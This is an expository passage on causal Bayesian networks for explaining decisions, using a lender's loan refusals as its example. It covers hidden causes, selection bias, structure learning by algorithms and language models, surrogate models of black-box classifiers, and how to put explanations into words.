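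The lender is in a weaker position still, because it records only missed payments, overdraft use and the decision. Each pair of these is related whether or not we know the third, so all six acyclic ways of directing the three links fit the records equally well. The decision comes after the file, so it can't cause the other two. But the relation between missed payments and overdraft use could still run in either direction or come from a hidden cause. Imposing high overdraft use gives a refusal probability of 0.372 if overdraft use leads to missed payments, and 0.301 otherwise.

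### Causes that nobody records

An effect is "identified" if the assumed graph and the recorded data together determine it. In the original loan network, adjusting for missed payments identifies the effect of overdraft use on refusals. Suppose the lender loses its payment records and has only its records of overdraft use and decisions. Overdraft use might cause the whole difference between the refusal rates of 0.372 and 0.107. Or a hidden cause might account for all of it, in which case imposing either level of overdraft use would give a refusal rate of 0.173. Both possibilities produce the same records, so analyzing them cannot show which is true.

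The records still limit how large the effect can be. Of all applicants, 9.3 percent had high overdraft use and were refused. Another 75 percent had low use, and nobody knows what the system would have decided if their use had been high. The refusal rate under imposed high use would be 0.093 if it had accepted them all and 0.843 if it had refused them all. The same reasoning puts the rate under imposed low use between 0.080 and 0.330. High overdraft use could therefore lower the probability of refusal by as much as 0.237 or raise it by as much as 0.763. For yes-or-no variables, these limits always span a range of exactly 1, so without a further assumption we can't tell from them even whether the effect is positive or negative.

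Explanations that name a latent variable have another weakness, because the modeller decides what the variable means. Suppose a second modeller replaces "disrupted income" with "money trouble of any kind" and assumes that it affects 30 percent of applicants instead of 10. The second network has these probabilities, with everything else unchanged:

| Probability | With money trouble | Without |
|---|---|---|
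| High overdraft use | 0.511 | 0.138 |
| Missed payments, if the file is the applicant's own | 0.326 | 0.010 |

Apart from rounding, this network predicts the same mixture of files and refusals as the original, so the lender's records support both equally. But the MAP explanation of a refusal changes from "neither cause" to "money trouble without a mix-up", which has a probability of 0.559.

The number of states is also the modeller's choice. Income could be steady, reduced or lost instead of steady or disrupted, and the lender could not tell from its three recorded facts which version was better. In an earlier example, splitting disrupted income into five kinds changed the most probable explanation. An explanation that names a latent variable should therefore come with the modeller's definition of it and some evidence from outside the files, such as a survey of applicants' incomes.

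### Records that past decisions have shaped

A lender learns whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan, so repayment data cover only accepted applicants. This can reverse the relation between two facts about applicants. Among all applicants, missed payments are more than twice as common on files with high overdraft use as on files with low use. Among accepted applicants, they appear on 1.8 percent of files with high use and 4.6 percent of files with low use, because the system rarely accepts anyone with both high overdraft use and missed payments. An analyst who saw only the accepted files might conclude that heavy overdraft users are unusually reliable payers.

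*Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013) shows that selection can make the Markov condition fail in the selected group, and deals with this by including selection in a graph of the wider population. Selection does not change the answers to some queries. Among accepted applicants with both marks on file, the probability of a disrupted income is still 0.740, because the decision is independent of income once we know the file. With missed payments as the only evidence, however, restricting the query to accepted applicants lowers the probability from 0.449 to 0.277. A lender can get unselected data by approving a small random sample of the applications it would normally refuse, but some of those loans will go unpaid.

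Decisions can also change the applicants. Suppose everyone the system refuses applies again, and by then half of those with low overdraft use have become heavily overdrawn because they could not get the loan. The proportion refused a second time rises from 0.51 to 0.58. A network of a single application can show that overdraft use contributed to the second refusal, but not that the first refusal contributed to the overdraft use. A network with separate nodes for each application can show both without creating a loop. Building it would require records that follow the same people over time.

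Pooling records from different years can make unrelated causes look related. For example, a recession might raise the share of applicants with disrupted incomes from 10 to 30 percent in the same year that a merger of credit databases raises the share with mixed-up files from 5 to 15 percent. Within each year, the two causes are independent. But if we pool equal numbers of applicants from before and after, 12.5 percent of those with disrupted incomes have mixed-up files, compared with 9.4 percent of the rest. The year acts as a hidden common cause, and an algorithm given data on both facts but not the date could mistake the correlation for a causal link.

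### How accurate the graphs are

Many causal graphs start from expert knowledge. For the diagnostic tool in *Urinary tract infections in children*, a core team drafted a graph, and a wider group of specialists then confirmed, corrected or expanded it. Many of the arrows were uncontroversial because they joined events that happen in a clear order. Experts can disagree a good deal about less visible processes. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph of Alzheimer's disease that keeps an arrow if at least two of five experts included it, even if the other three left it out.

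Readers often can't check an expert's reasons for drawing an arrow. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 published graphs and found that about 70 percent had no stated justification for their arrows, while 15 percent cited published evidence. In 54 percent of cases, the researchers adjusted for different variables from those indicated by their own graph, sometimes because they lacked the data.

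Structure-learning algorithms work from data instead. Some test for independences, and others search for the graph with the best score. Researchers usually test them on artificial data from a known network, which satisfies the algorithms' assumptions better than real data would. In *Large-scale empirical validation of Bayesian Network structure learning algorithms with noisy data*, Constantinou, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested 15 algorithms on data from six networks after introducing missing and incorrect values, merging categories and removing variables. They concluded from about 10,000 learned graphs that the usual tests may overstate real accuracy by 10 to more than 50 percent. They also found that a graph with a better score was not necessarily a more accurate causal graph.

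Language models are a third source, because they can propose arrows from the names and descriptions of the variables. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced PromptBN, which prompts a model for the whole graph at once. They count how many arrows must be added, removed or reversed to correct the result. The table compares PromptBN, using OpenAI's o3 model, with the best of three standard algorithms, each trained on 100 records. An empty graph would need one correction for each arrow in the true graph.

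| Network | Variables | Arrows in the true graph | Corrections to PromptBN's graph | Corrections to the best algorithm's graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Child (heart disease in newborns) | 20 | 25 | 21.6 | 20 |
| Insurance (car insurance) | 27 | 52 | 35.6 | 51 |
| Alarm (intensive care) | 37 | 46 | 41.8 | 46 |
| Hailfinder (severe weather) | 56 | 66 | 76.8 | 72 |

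PromptBN reproduced Asia exactly and did clearly better than an empty graph on Insurance. On Hailfinder, an empty graph would have been closer to the truth than either method. Comparing error counts with those of an empty graph is necessary because a method can sometimes lower its error count just by proposing very few links. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, a random graph with the same number of links as the learned graph. The counts in the table also compare equivalence classes rather than individual graphs, so the reversed loan network would have no errors even though it gives the wrong answer for imposed overdraft use.

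Asia dates from the 1980s and appears throughout the literature, so a language model may have memorized it. Zhang and colleagues argue that PromptBN reasons instead, because its results generally got worse when they withheld the variables' names or descriptions. This argument isn't convincing for Asia, which the model still reproduced exactly in both tests. When Srivastava and colleagues gave a model only a network's name and its list of variables, it supplied every arrow of Asia but did poorly on Insurance, and it supplied no correct arrows for four graphs from recent research. PromptBN's exact result on Asia is therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning, though its result on Insurance is harder to attribute to memory.

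Newer networks give a fairer test. On three of them, PromptBN's graphs needed 15.2, 45.0 and 15.6 corrections, compared with 13.0, 29.0 and 30.8 for the best of the three standard algorithms, so PromptBN did better only on the third. A later paper, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026), still treats its results on the standard networks as supplementary because the models have probably seen those networks in training.

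*KG-SoftMAP* (2026) disguised the networks by giving a model paraphrased descriptions without the variables' names. The model still reproduced the Asia network exactly. On the Child network, it found 80 percent of the true arrows, but only 54 percent of the arrows it proposed were correct.

The broadest of the 2026 comparisons, *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2026), covers 26 networks. Kitson and Constantinou gave three standard algorithms 10,000 clean records per sample and gave three small language models disguised variable names. The algorithms together found 80 percent of the true links and the language models 60 percent. The algorithms got the direction right for 77 percent of the links they found, and the language models for 96 percent. The disguise was imperfect, because the model that wrote the new names and descriptions had access to each network's definition.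 A later audit found no sign that easily recognised networks gained more from combining the algorithms with the language models, but Kitson and Constantinou still regard the models' possible recognition of the networks as a threat to their results.

The kinds of error matter more for explanation than the number of errors. Among the false arrows that the language models proposed, 31 percent joined a cause to an indirect effect and 30 percent joined two effects of a common cause. In the loan example, the first error would be an arrow from disrupted income straight to the refusal, and the second would be an arrow between missed payments and overdraft use. An explanation based on the first arrow would imply that the system had responded to applicants' income, which it never received. The algorithms' most common error was getting the direction wrong, which accounted for 60 percent of their false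 arrows.

### Remedies and their costs

Since algorithms are better at finding links and language models at directing them, it makes sense to combine the two. Kitson and Constantinou averaged proposals from both and scored the results with F1, which combines the share of true arrows found with the share of proposed arrows that are correct. The combination scored 0.76, against 0.66 for the algorithms and 0.57 for the language models. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, consult an expert only where several algorithms disagree. In their simulations, adding the expert improved on combining the algorithms alone only if the expert's answers were better than guesses.

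An analyst can also test a finished graph against data. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) proposes counting how many of the independences implied by a graph are contradicted by the data, then comparing that count with the counts for copies of the graph with shuffled node labels. The test can expose a bad graph, but it cannot choose between graphs that imply the same independences. If an algorithm learned the graph from the same data, agreement with those data is weak evidence for it.

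If the direction of an arrow remains unknown, the analyst can report the answer for every graph in the equivalence class. For the loan network with all five variables recorded, the probability of refusal if overdraft use is set to high is either 0.301 or 0.372. A large network may have too many equivalent graphs to list. The method also doesn't allow for hidden causes unless the analyst adds them.

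A credal network gives a range for each uncertain probability in its tables, and a query returns the lowest and highest answers that those ranges allow. Suppose the prior probability of a disrupted income is between 0.05 and 0.20, and the probability of missed payments with neither cause is between 0.02 and 0.10. For an applicant with both marks on file, the probability of a disrupted income is then between 0.46 and 0.91, instead of exactly 0.740, so the analyst can no longer say that a disrupted income is more likely than not. The range reflects the uncertainty in the tables better than a single number does, but it is less useful, and finding it exactly in a large network is in general as hard as finding a MAP explanation. A credal network also keeps the same arrows, so it does not account for errors in the graph.

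Experiments can show which arrows belong in the causal graph. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can find the direct causes of an outcome by choosing observations and experiments within a limited budget. The variables had meaningless names, so the models could not rely on memory. To show that a cause is direct, an experimenter has to change it while holding the other candidates fixed, since changing an indirect cause also changes the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when it received data from such controlled experiments, and in 9 when it received the same amount of data from uncontrolled ones.

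Most models did worse when they had to design the experiments themselves. With a budget 125 times larger, Sonnet 4.6 raised its success rate from 17 to 78 percent, but it still hardly ever ran a controlled experiment. GPT-6 Astra ran them without being told to and found exactly the right causes every time. An ordinary statistical procedure succeeded in 299 of 300 trials with the standard budget and in 60 of 300 with a fifth of that budget, so the budget can matter as much as the method. None of these tests included hidden variables. Recovering a whole graph is harder than finding the direct causes of one outcome. In *CausaLab* (2026), which also lets models choose experiments, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.8 errors in graphs of only seven variables.

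A lender can easily confirm the arrows from missed payments and overdraft use to the refusal by rerunning its software on edited files, but testing the arrow between income and overdraft use requires an experiment on people. Imposing heavy overdrafts on about 350 randomly chosen applicants would probably be enough to tell a refusal rate of 0.301 from one of 0.372, but no lender could justify it. Paying off applicants' overdrafts would be acceptable, but the refusal rates predicted by the two graphs are then closer together, at 0.124 and 0.107. Telling those apart would take about 2,700 applicants, and the experiment would need someone to fund the repayments.

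## Networks fitted to another system's decisions

A lender, or an outside auditor with permission to submit test files, can run the lender's software on edited files without knowing how it works. If the auditor fits a Bayesian network to the resulting decisions, the network becomes a surrogate for software that may contain nothing like a network. The meaning of the network's arrows then depends largely on how the auditor chose the test files.

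### A network around a single case

Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models*, developed LINDA-BN, which fits a network to an opaque classifier's behaviour around one case. It assumes that every feature runs from 0 to 1, and it takes these steps:

1. Create 300 variations of the case by moving each feature, independently of the others, by a random amount of up to 0.1 either way.
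2. Record the classifier's output for each variation.
3. Divide each feature's values into four groups, since the network's tables need a limited number of values.
4. Learn a graph of the features and the output by hill climbing.
5. Calculate the probabilities of each variable's values, and show the whole network if it has at most ten variables. Otherwise, show only the Markov blanket of the output.

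Hill climbing adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time, and stops when no single change improves the graph's score. Moreira and colleagues describe a common score, the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises complexity:

score = ln P(data | graph, tables) − (k / 2) · ln n

Here n is the number of samples and k is the number of free parameters in the tables. With 300 samples, each additional parameter has to raise the first term by about 2.85 to be worth including.

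A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once we know the values in the blanket, learning the values of other variables in the network doesn't change the variable's probabilities. In the loan network, the blanket of the refusal consists of missed payments and overdraft use. The blanket of missed payments consists of disrupted income, the mix-up, the refusal and overdraft use, included as the refusal's other parent.

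LINDA-BN also labels each prediction. The label is "high confidence" if arrows run from features to the output and nearly all the variations get the same output. It is "contrast" if the network's most probable output differs from the one the classifier gave the original case, and "uncertain" if the two match but the probability is well below 1. A fourth label, for outputs unrelated to any feature, never occurred with variations of up to 0.1.

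Moreira and colleagues tested the method on two neural networks, one that predicted diabetes with 73.8 percent accuracy and one that diagnosed breast cancer with 98.4 percent accuracy. The table shows the labels for the diabetes test cases.

| Classifier's prediction | High confidence | Contrast | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, correctly | 76% | 18% | 6% |
| No diabetes, correctly | 96% | 0% | 4% |
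| Diabetes, wrongly | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| No diabetes, wrongly | 86% | 0% | 14% |

They suggest the labels could help identify mistakes, but the evidence is weak. Wrong predictions of diabetes got a warning more often than correct ones, yet most wrong predictions, whether of diabetes or of no diabetes, still got the high-confidence label. The method tests whether small changes alter the output, so it can miss errors that a classifier makes consistently. The label also depends on the size of the changes. With very small changes, 92 percent of diabetes cases counted as high confidence, while with changes of up to half the scale, almost 80 percent counted as uncertain.

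The high-confidence label has a more basic problem when all 300 outputs are the same. No feature made a difference to them, so the data don't support an arrow from any feature to the output. LINDA-BN still presents the features in the Markov blanket as the most relevant. In one breast cancer example, the network has arrows from six features to a diagnosis with a probability of 100%. Unless rounding hides a few exceptions, the outputs don't support those arrows.

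### Searching for the inputs that matter

*LaPLACE* (Minn, 2023) looks for the Markov blanket directly. The method creates test cases (5,000 in the experiments) by drawing each feature's value separately from its distribution in the training data, and records the classifier's outputs. It starts with a link between every feature and the output, then removes a link if the two are independent, either on their own or given some set of other features. Finally, it learns arrows and probability tables for the features that remain. Because the search first tests each feature alone, it would discard both inputs of the "exclusive or" fraud check described earlier.

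Minn compared LaPLACE with LIME, which fits a linear model around a case, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The data came from the ALARM network and from COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants. Random forests that used only the features LaPLACE selected had F1 scores of 0.981 on ALARM and 1.000 on COMPAS. The scores were 0.945 and 0.953 with LIME's features, and 0.959 and 0.932 with SHAP's.

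Minn calls this measure local accuracy, but it shows how well the selected features predict outcomes in the test data, not whether the explanation matches the classifier. A perfect score for predicting reoffending probably means that one of the features recorded the outcome.

A second measure, entropy, shows how much the selected features varied across explanations. LaPLACE's entropy for COMPAS was 2.31 bits, which is what we would expect if it selected almost the same five features every time. That consistency is reassuring for repeated explanations of one case, but explanations of different cases should differ if the classifier treats the cases differently.

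Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, use the fact that a classifier's output can't affect its inputs. The output therefore has no children, and its Markov blanket contains only its parents. They define the effect of a yes-or-no input X as the difference it makes when we hold all the other inputs fixed:

effect = P(y | do(X = yes), do(others)) − P(y | do(X = no), do(others))

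They prove that, for a parent of the output, this equals the same difference in ordinary conditional probabilities given the other parents. It is zero for any other input. In the loan example, averaging this effect for high overdraft use over all applicants gives 0.177, the same figure that the adjustment formula gives.

Their method also searches for combinations of features. In German credit data, it found that a random forest favoured skilled foreign workers with no other debtors or guarantors, although being a foreign worker counted against applicants in general. For one person in US census data whose predicted income was low, being unmarried had an effect of 0.307 and lacking a college education 0.097. LIME and Shapley values also identified four of the five features that the method identified. This agreement is encouraging, but all three methods could be wrong in the same way, and Li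 and colleagues did not check their effects against how the classifier's output changed when its inputs were changed.

Their proof assumes that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, drop this assumption. They use an algorithm that can draw a double-headed arrow between two variables, which means that the variables share a hidden cause and neither causes the other. As in the work of Li and colleagues, no arrow may lead from the output to a feature.

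They tested the idea on 5,000 artificial images in which vertical bars and circles made a "yes" label more likely. Circles also made rectangles more likely, so rectangles were associated with the label without affecting it. They trained a neural network to predict the label, then left circles out of the list of features. The algorithm still correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the output. It joined rectangles to the output with a double-headed arrow, showing that something was missing from the list.

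Sani and colleagues had no known correct answers to check their results against for real images. For a classifier of bird photographs, wing shape and wing pattern were the most stable causes across 50 resampled datasets. They found this plausible but noted that they are not experts on birds.

### How the choice of test files shapes the graph

LINDA-BN and LaPLACE vary each input independently, which removes any relation between the inputs. If an auditor sent the lender's software equal numbers of the four possible files, a network fitted to the answers would give different probabilities from one fitted to real applicants.

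| Probability | Real applicants | Auditor's test files |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.173 | 0.450 |
| Refusal, given high overdraft use | 0.372 | 0.575 |
| Refusal, given low overdraft use | 0.107 | 0.325 |
| Missed payments, given refusal | 0.583 | 0.861 |

Only the four entries in the table for refusal are the same in both networks. The other figures in the right-hand column reflect the auditor's choice of files, so we can't use the surrogate to estimate how common anything is among applicants. We also can't use it to show that missed payments and overdraft use tend to occur together. Moreira and colleagues present the links in their network as an explanation of why features contributed to a prediction, but LINDA-BN has already removed the relations between features that this explanation would need.

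Varying the inputs independently has a large advantage, however, because it turns the test files into a randomised experiment, in which an input that the software ignores will be unrelated to the output except by chance. With real records, the Markov blanket of a decision can easily contain variables that the system never reads. Suppose the lender's payment records are missing but a survey has recorded applicants' incomes. Among applicants with high overdraft use, the system refuses 65 percent of those with a disrupted income and 26 percent of the rest. Disrupted income therefore enters the blanket in place of the missing payment records.

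Records may also include events after the decision. If refused applicants often complain, and so do applicants with a lawyer, the Markov blanket of the refusal will contain both the complaint and whether the applicant had a lawyer. The analyst has to leave later events out of the data. Forbidding arrows out of the decision isn't enough, because the algorithm may then draw an arrow from the complaint to the refusal.

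The choice between the two kinds of data affects whether discrimination can be detected. Minn suggests that LaPLACE can reveal unfairness by including race or gender in the blanket, even when the influence is indirect. But because LaPLACE draws each feature separately, it would miss a system that never uses applicants' race but penalises a postcode where most residents belong to one group. Real records could reveal the difference in treatment, though they might wrongly suggest that the system uses race.

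Even with well-chosen test files, the arrows can point the wrong way. If only missed payments affect the refusal, the graphs M → R and R → M fit the answers equally well. LINDA-BN can therefore place the output above the features in the graph. Moreira and colleagues warn against reading such a graph causally, and suggest it may mean the case is close to the boundary between two decisions. The more basic explanation is that hill climbing is not given the order of the features and the output. The analyst can supply that order by forbidding arrows out of the output.

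### Fidelity, coverage and simplicity

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the system's. A faithful surrogate should repeat the system's mistakes, so its outputs have to be compared with the system's outputs rather than the true outcomes. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, measure the share of decisions that match, both overall and separately for the system's positive and negative decisions.

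The separate shares matter when one decision is rare. Suppose the lender refuses only files with both missed payments and high overdraft use, and we consider two simple surrogates.

| Surrogate | All decisions matched | Refusals matched | Acceptances matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse anyone with missed payments | 92.2% | 100% | 91.8% |
| Accept everyone | 94.3% | 0% | 100% |

The surrogate that accepts everyone has the higher overall fidelity, but it cannot be used to explain refusals. The other surrogate also has high overall fidelity, although the lender would accept 58 percent of the people that this surrogate refuses.

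Poyiadzi and colleagues describe a trade-off between fidelity, simplicity and coverage, which is the range of cases the surrogate has to describe. The rule "refuse anyone with missed payments" matches every decision about applicants with high overdraft use, but they are only a quarter of all applicants. To match every applicant's decision, the rule must also include overdraft use. Reducing coverage thus allows a simpler surrogate, but someone may apply it to cases it doesn't cover.

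In one experiment, Poyiadzi and colleagues explained a single output of a neural network by fitting a linear surrogate to 2,000 points around it. The surrogate's weight for one feature was positive when the points covered a wide area and negative when they covered a smaller one. Someone who saw only one of these surrogates could draw the wrong conclusion about which way the feature pushes the output. They recommend fitting surrogates over a range of areas and checking where the explanation changes. This would be a sensible addition to LINDA-BN as well.

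More flexible surrogates can improve fidelity without reducing coverage. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) used a nonlinear surrogate instead of a linear one and changed how they sampled nearby cases. This reduced the typical error by 32 percent on average compared with other local methods. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model and a human analyst each wrote surrogates for 32 medical models. The language model's surrogates were closer to the originals for 28 of the 32, with an average error of 0.126 in log odds, compared with 0.186 for the analyst's. An error of 0.126 would turn a probability of 0.50 into 0.53. But the language model's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, so few readers could grasp one as a whole.

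Scores for whole systems also need a baseline. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) scores a set of features by the probability that two random cases get the same output if they agree on those features. If the lender refused everyone with missed payments and nobody else, missed payments would score 1. Overdraft use would score 0.773, only slightly more than the 0.767 for an empty set of features.

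A surrogate with high fidelity may still reach its decisions for different reasons than the system it imitates. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open language models could stand in for closed ones. It compared eleven models on their answers and on the effect of leaving out each part of the input. Agreement was considerably higher on answers than on which parts mattered. The gap reversed when both models answered correctly, so part of the agreement on answers may reflect questions that were easy or hard for both. An auditor should therefore compare both the outputs of the surrogate and the system and how those outputs respond to changes in the input.

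### Networks fitted to the answers of language models

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, fitted Bayesian networks to the judgements of more than 20 language models. They gave each model stories about the economy, the weather or society in which two independent causes could produce the same effect. The model then answered 11 kinds of question, such as how likely one cause was, given the effect and the other cause. The stories contained no probabilities, so there were no correct answers. They tested whether a single network could account for all of a model's judgements.

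The fitted networks used a "noisy-OR" table, in which each cause has its own chance of producing the effect:

P(effect | c₁, c₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^c₁ (1 − m₂)^c₂

Here c is 1 if a cause is present and 0 if absent, and m is its strength. The "leak", b, is the probability of the effect when neither cause is present. To test the fit, the researchers left out one kind of question, fitted the network to the other ten and used it to predict the omitted answers.

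*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) reports R² scores from this test for the original stories. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average answer. The median was 0.933 when models answered immediately and 0.941 when they reasoned first. Their scores ranged from 0.277 to 0.99, and 48 students in an earlier experiment scored 0.937.

The fitted numbers also show how the models differ from people. Suppose each cause is present half the time and we know that the effect occurred. With a leak of 0.05 and strengths of 0.8, the probability of one cause is 0.94 if the other is absent but only 0.54 if the other is present. With a leak of 0.4 and strengths of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.64 and 0.55. This gap of 0.09 equals the average gap in the students' answers. In Dettki's comparison, 24 of 30 model configurations showed more explaining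 away than the students did. Unlike people, most models gave little weight to causes that the story didn't mention.

Dettki and colleagues also replaced the variables' names with random strings and added irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed. Irrelevant text made many other models less consistent, but reasoning before answering often helped.

Predicting answers not used in the fitting is a stricter test than any in the work on LINDA-BN or LaPLACE. But the prompts told the models which variables caused which, so a good fit shows that their answers are consistent with a graph they were given. It doesn't show which graph a model would use to assess a loan application. Every question also concerned the same three-variable structure. The prompts didn't specify whether to consider unmentioned causes, which may explain part of the difference between the models' answers and people's.

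A good fit also does not show that a model calculates probabilities the way a Bayesian network does. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) separates a decision-maker's beliefs, the value it expects from each option and its final choice. Different beliefs can lead to the same expected values, and different expected values can lead to the same choice, so a language model can choose as a Bayesian would without having the same beliefs or expected values.

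Other researchers fit surrogates without a causal graph. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) describes prompting language models with many simulated patients and fitting a surrogate to the models' predictions, which exposed biases and medical inaccuracies. *LAMP* (2025) describes asking a language model which factors influenced its classification, then changing the factors' weights and asking for new probabilities. Linear surrogates built this way predicted the model's stated probabilities better than LIME's did. However, these surrogates depend on the model's account of its reasons, and changing a stated weight may not have the same effect as changing the text.

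### What behaviour alone can reveal

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how well an ideal observer, with unlimited data and no statistical errors, could use an AI system's behaviour to predict its decisions in a new situation. The observer sees the circumstances, the decisions and how well they turned out. Bellot, Richens and Everitt assume that the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whatever that model predicts will work best. They also assume "grounding", meaning that the model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the familiar environment.

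The main example is a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B. In the familiar environment, 40 percent of patients have a particular level of blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B for half of them. In a new environment, every patient also takes a second drug that sets their blood pressure to this level. Treatment A may not be the better choice there, despite its better results in the familiar environment, because the patients who naturally had this level may differ from the others in ways that nobody recorded.

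For the other 60 percent of patients, the observer has never seen what either treatment does at this blood pressure. Treatment A could therefore work for anywhere between 40 and 100 percent of all patients and treatment B for between 20 and 80 percent, so the advantage of A over B lies between −40 and 80 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the familiar data. In one, A works for 80 percent of patients and B for 20 percent, while in the other, A works for 40 percent and B for 80 percent. Systems with these two models would have behaved identically so far but would now choose different treatments.

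Prediction is easier when the new situation resembles the old one. Suppose 90 percent of patients already had the relevant blood pressure, and that patients who both had it and were treated successfully made up 80 percent of all patients under A and 30 percent under B. Even if A failed for the other 10 percent of patients and B worked for all of them, A would still be better by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the observer could rule out B. But if the observer and the system know only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, the observer cannot rule out either treatment, however much past behaviour they have seen.

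Weaker assumptions widen the limits. If the system's beliefs about the familiar environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (a measure of how much two distributions differ), the lower limit on A's advantage falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. Observing the system in several environments or knowing something about the causal graph narrows the limits.

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether behaviour can show that a system considers its own decisions fair. They measure how much better or worse the result for the same person would have been, according to the system's internal model, if that person had belonged to a different group. The values consistent with the system's behaviour always span a range of 1 that includes zero. Behaviour therefore can't show that the system believes it is treating someone unfairly, or that it believes it is close to fair. This limit applies to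 the system's beliefs, and an auditor can still query the system to find out whether its decision changes when the group on the form is changed.

### Checking a surrogate with further queries

Unlike Bellot's observer, the auditor can put the system in the new situation and see what it does. In the maze experiment described earlier, the analysts had to move the pill to learn what the agent followed. Sani and colleagues cite a similar case, in which researchers had photographs of the same skin lesions with and without violet markings. The markings substantially changed how likely a commercial system was to classify a lesion as cancer.

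Surrogates need only this kind of access. An auditor can fit one to software whose code is secret, or to a neural network whose code would explain little, and then test its predictions. If the surrogate implies that the lender would accept an applicant without the missed payments, the auditor can submit an application without them. If the software's decisions are partly random, the auditor has to submit the application many times and compare the proportion accepted with the surrogate's prediction.

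Repeated checks can also support a numerical guarantee. Suppose the software always gives the same answer to the same file, and the surrogate matches it on 299 new files drawn at random from real applications. If the surrogate disagreed with the software on more than 1 percent of applications, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of matching all 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495. The files have to be new because a surrogate will do well on the files used to fit it. The guarantee applies only to applications like those tested, and the auditor has to repeat the checks whenever the lender changes its software.

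## Putting the answer into words for the people affected

A refused applicant needs the decision explained in sentences rather than probability tables, so a surrogate can be of little use to them even if it matches the lender's software on every new file. The writer must choose which facts to mention, in what order, and how strongly to word them. These choices can mislead a reader even when every probability behind them is correct.

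### Following the evidence to the target

*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that makes these choices automatically. A factor argument is a path, or several joined paths, from known facts to the target through the network's probability tables, or factors. The program finds the paths, measures how much each one changes the target, selects which paths to describe together and fills in sentence templates.

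It measures a path one table at a time. Suppose the path goes from variable Y to variable X, and their shared table also contains a third variable, Z. The program multiplies each entry by what the path has established about Y so far, adds up the entries for each value of X, and divides by the same sum without the evidence:

step effect on x = Σ table(x, y, z) · update(y) / Σ table(x, y, z)

Both sums run over y and z. If Y is a known fact, its update is 1 for the recorded value and 0 for the others. The result is the update for the next step. The strength of the whole argument is the logarithm of the ratio of the final update for the target value in question to the average update for the other values.

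Suppose the lender's file shows missed payments and high overdraft use, and the target is a disrupted income. The table for overdraft use gives 0.70 and 0.20, and their ratio, 3.5, is the correct likelihood ratio. The table for missed payments also includes the mix-up, which is not on the path. The worked example by Sevilla and colleagues weights all values of such a variable equally, however rare. The program would therefore treat mixed-up files as half of all files and get (0.60 + 0.70) / (0.05 + 0.70), or 1.73, instead of the correct ratio of 7.33.

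Multiplying the prior odds by both effects gives a probability of 0.40 for a disrupted income instead of 0.740. The text would also get the order of importance wrong, describing the overdraft use as strong evidence and the missed payments as moderate evidence, although the missed payments have the greater weight of evidence.

Sevilla and colleagues call the step effect "purely heuristic" and say it has no clear probabilistic meaning. They tested it with random queries on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables, comparing its answers with those of loopy belief propagation. The average error was between 0.07 and 0.14, and the method tended to exaggerate the strength of arguments. The rank correlation was at least 0.92, which they take as a sign that the program focuses on the right things. But this correlation compares answers to different queries, so it doesn't show whether the arguments within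 one explanation are in the right order, and readers depend on that order to see which fact mattered most.

The method becomes slow in large networks, and Sevilla and colleagues recommend it for networks with around 20 variables and a treewidth of 2. Exact inference is easy in networks that small, so a more faithful program could use the paths to organise the text and calculate the strength of the evidence exactly.

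### When two arguments belong together

Some facts have to be explained together. Sevilla and colleagues compare the effect of the joined paths with the product of their separate effects, and describe the paths separately only if the two results are close. Their simplest example amounts to a light that comes on only when two fair coins both land heads. Learning that one coin landed heads multiplies the odds that the light is on by 3. Two separate arguments would multiply the odds by 9, but two heads make it certain that the light is on, so the program has to present them as one argument.

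The loan example needs this rule when the target is a mix-up. By the program's measure, missed payments alone favour a mix-up by a factor of 2.15, and high overdraft use alone has no effect. Together they favour it by only 1.47, because of explaining away. The program would join the two facts if its threshold for the difference in logarithms were below 0.39. This is an advantage over a list of separate factors, which could not show why overdraft use matters to whether the file was mixed up.

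### What the templates add

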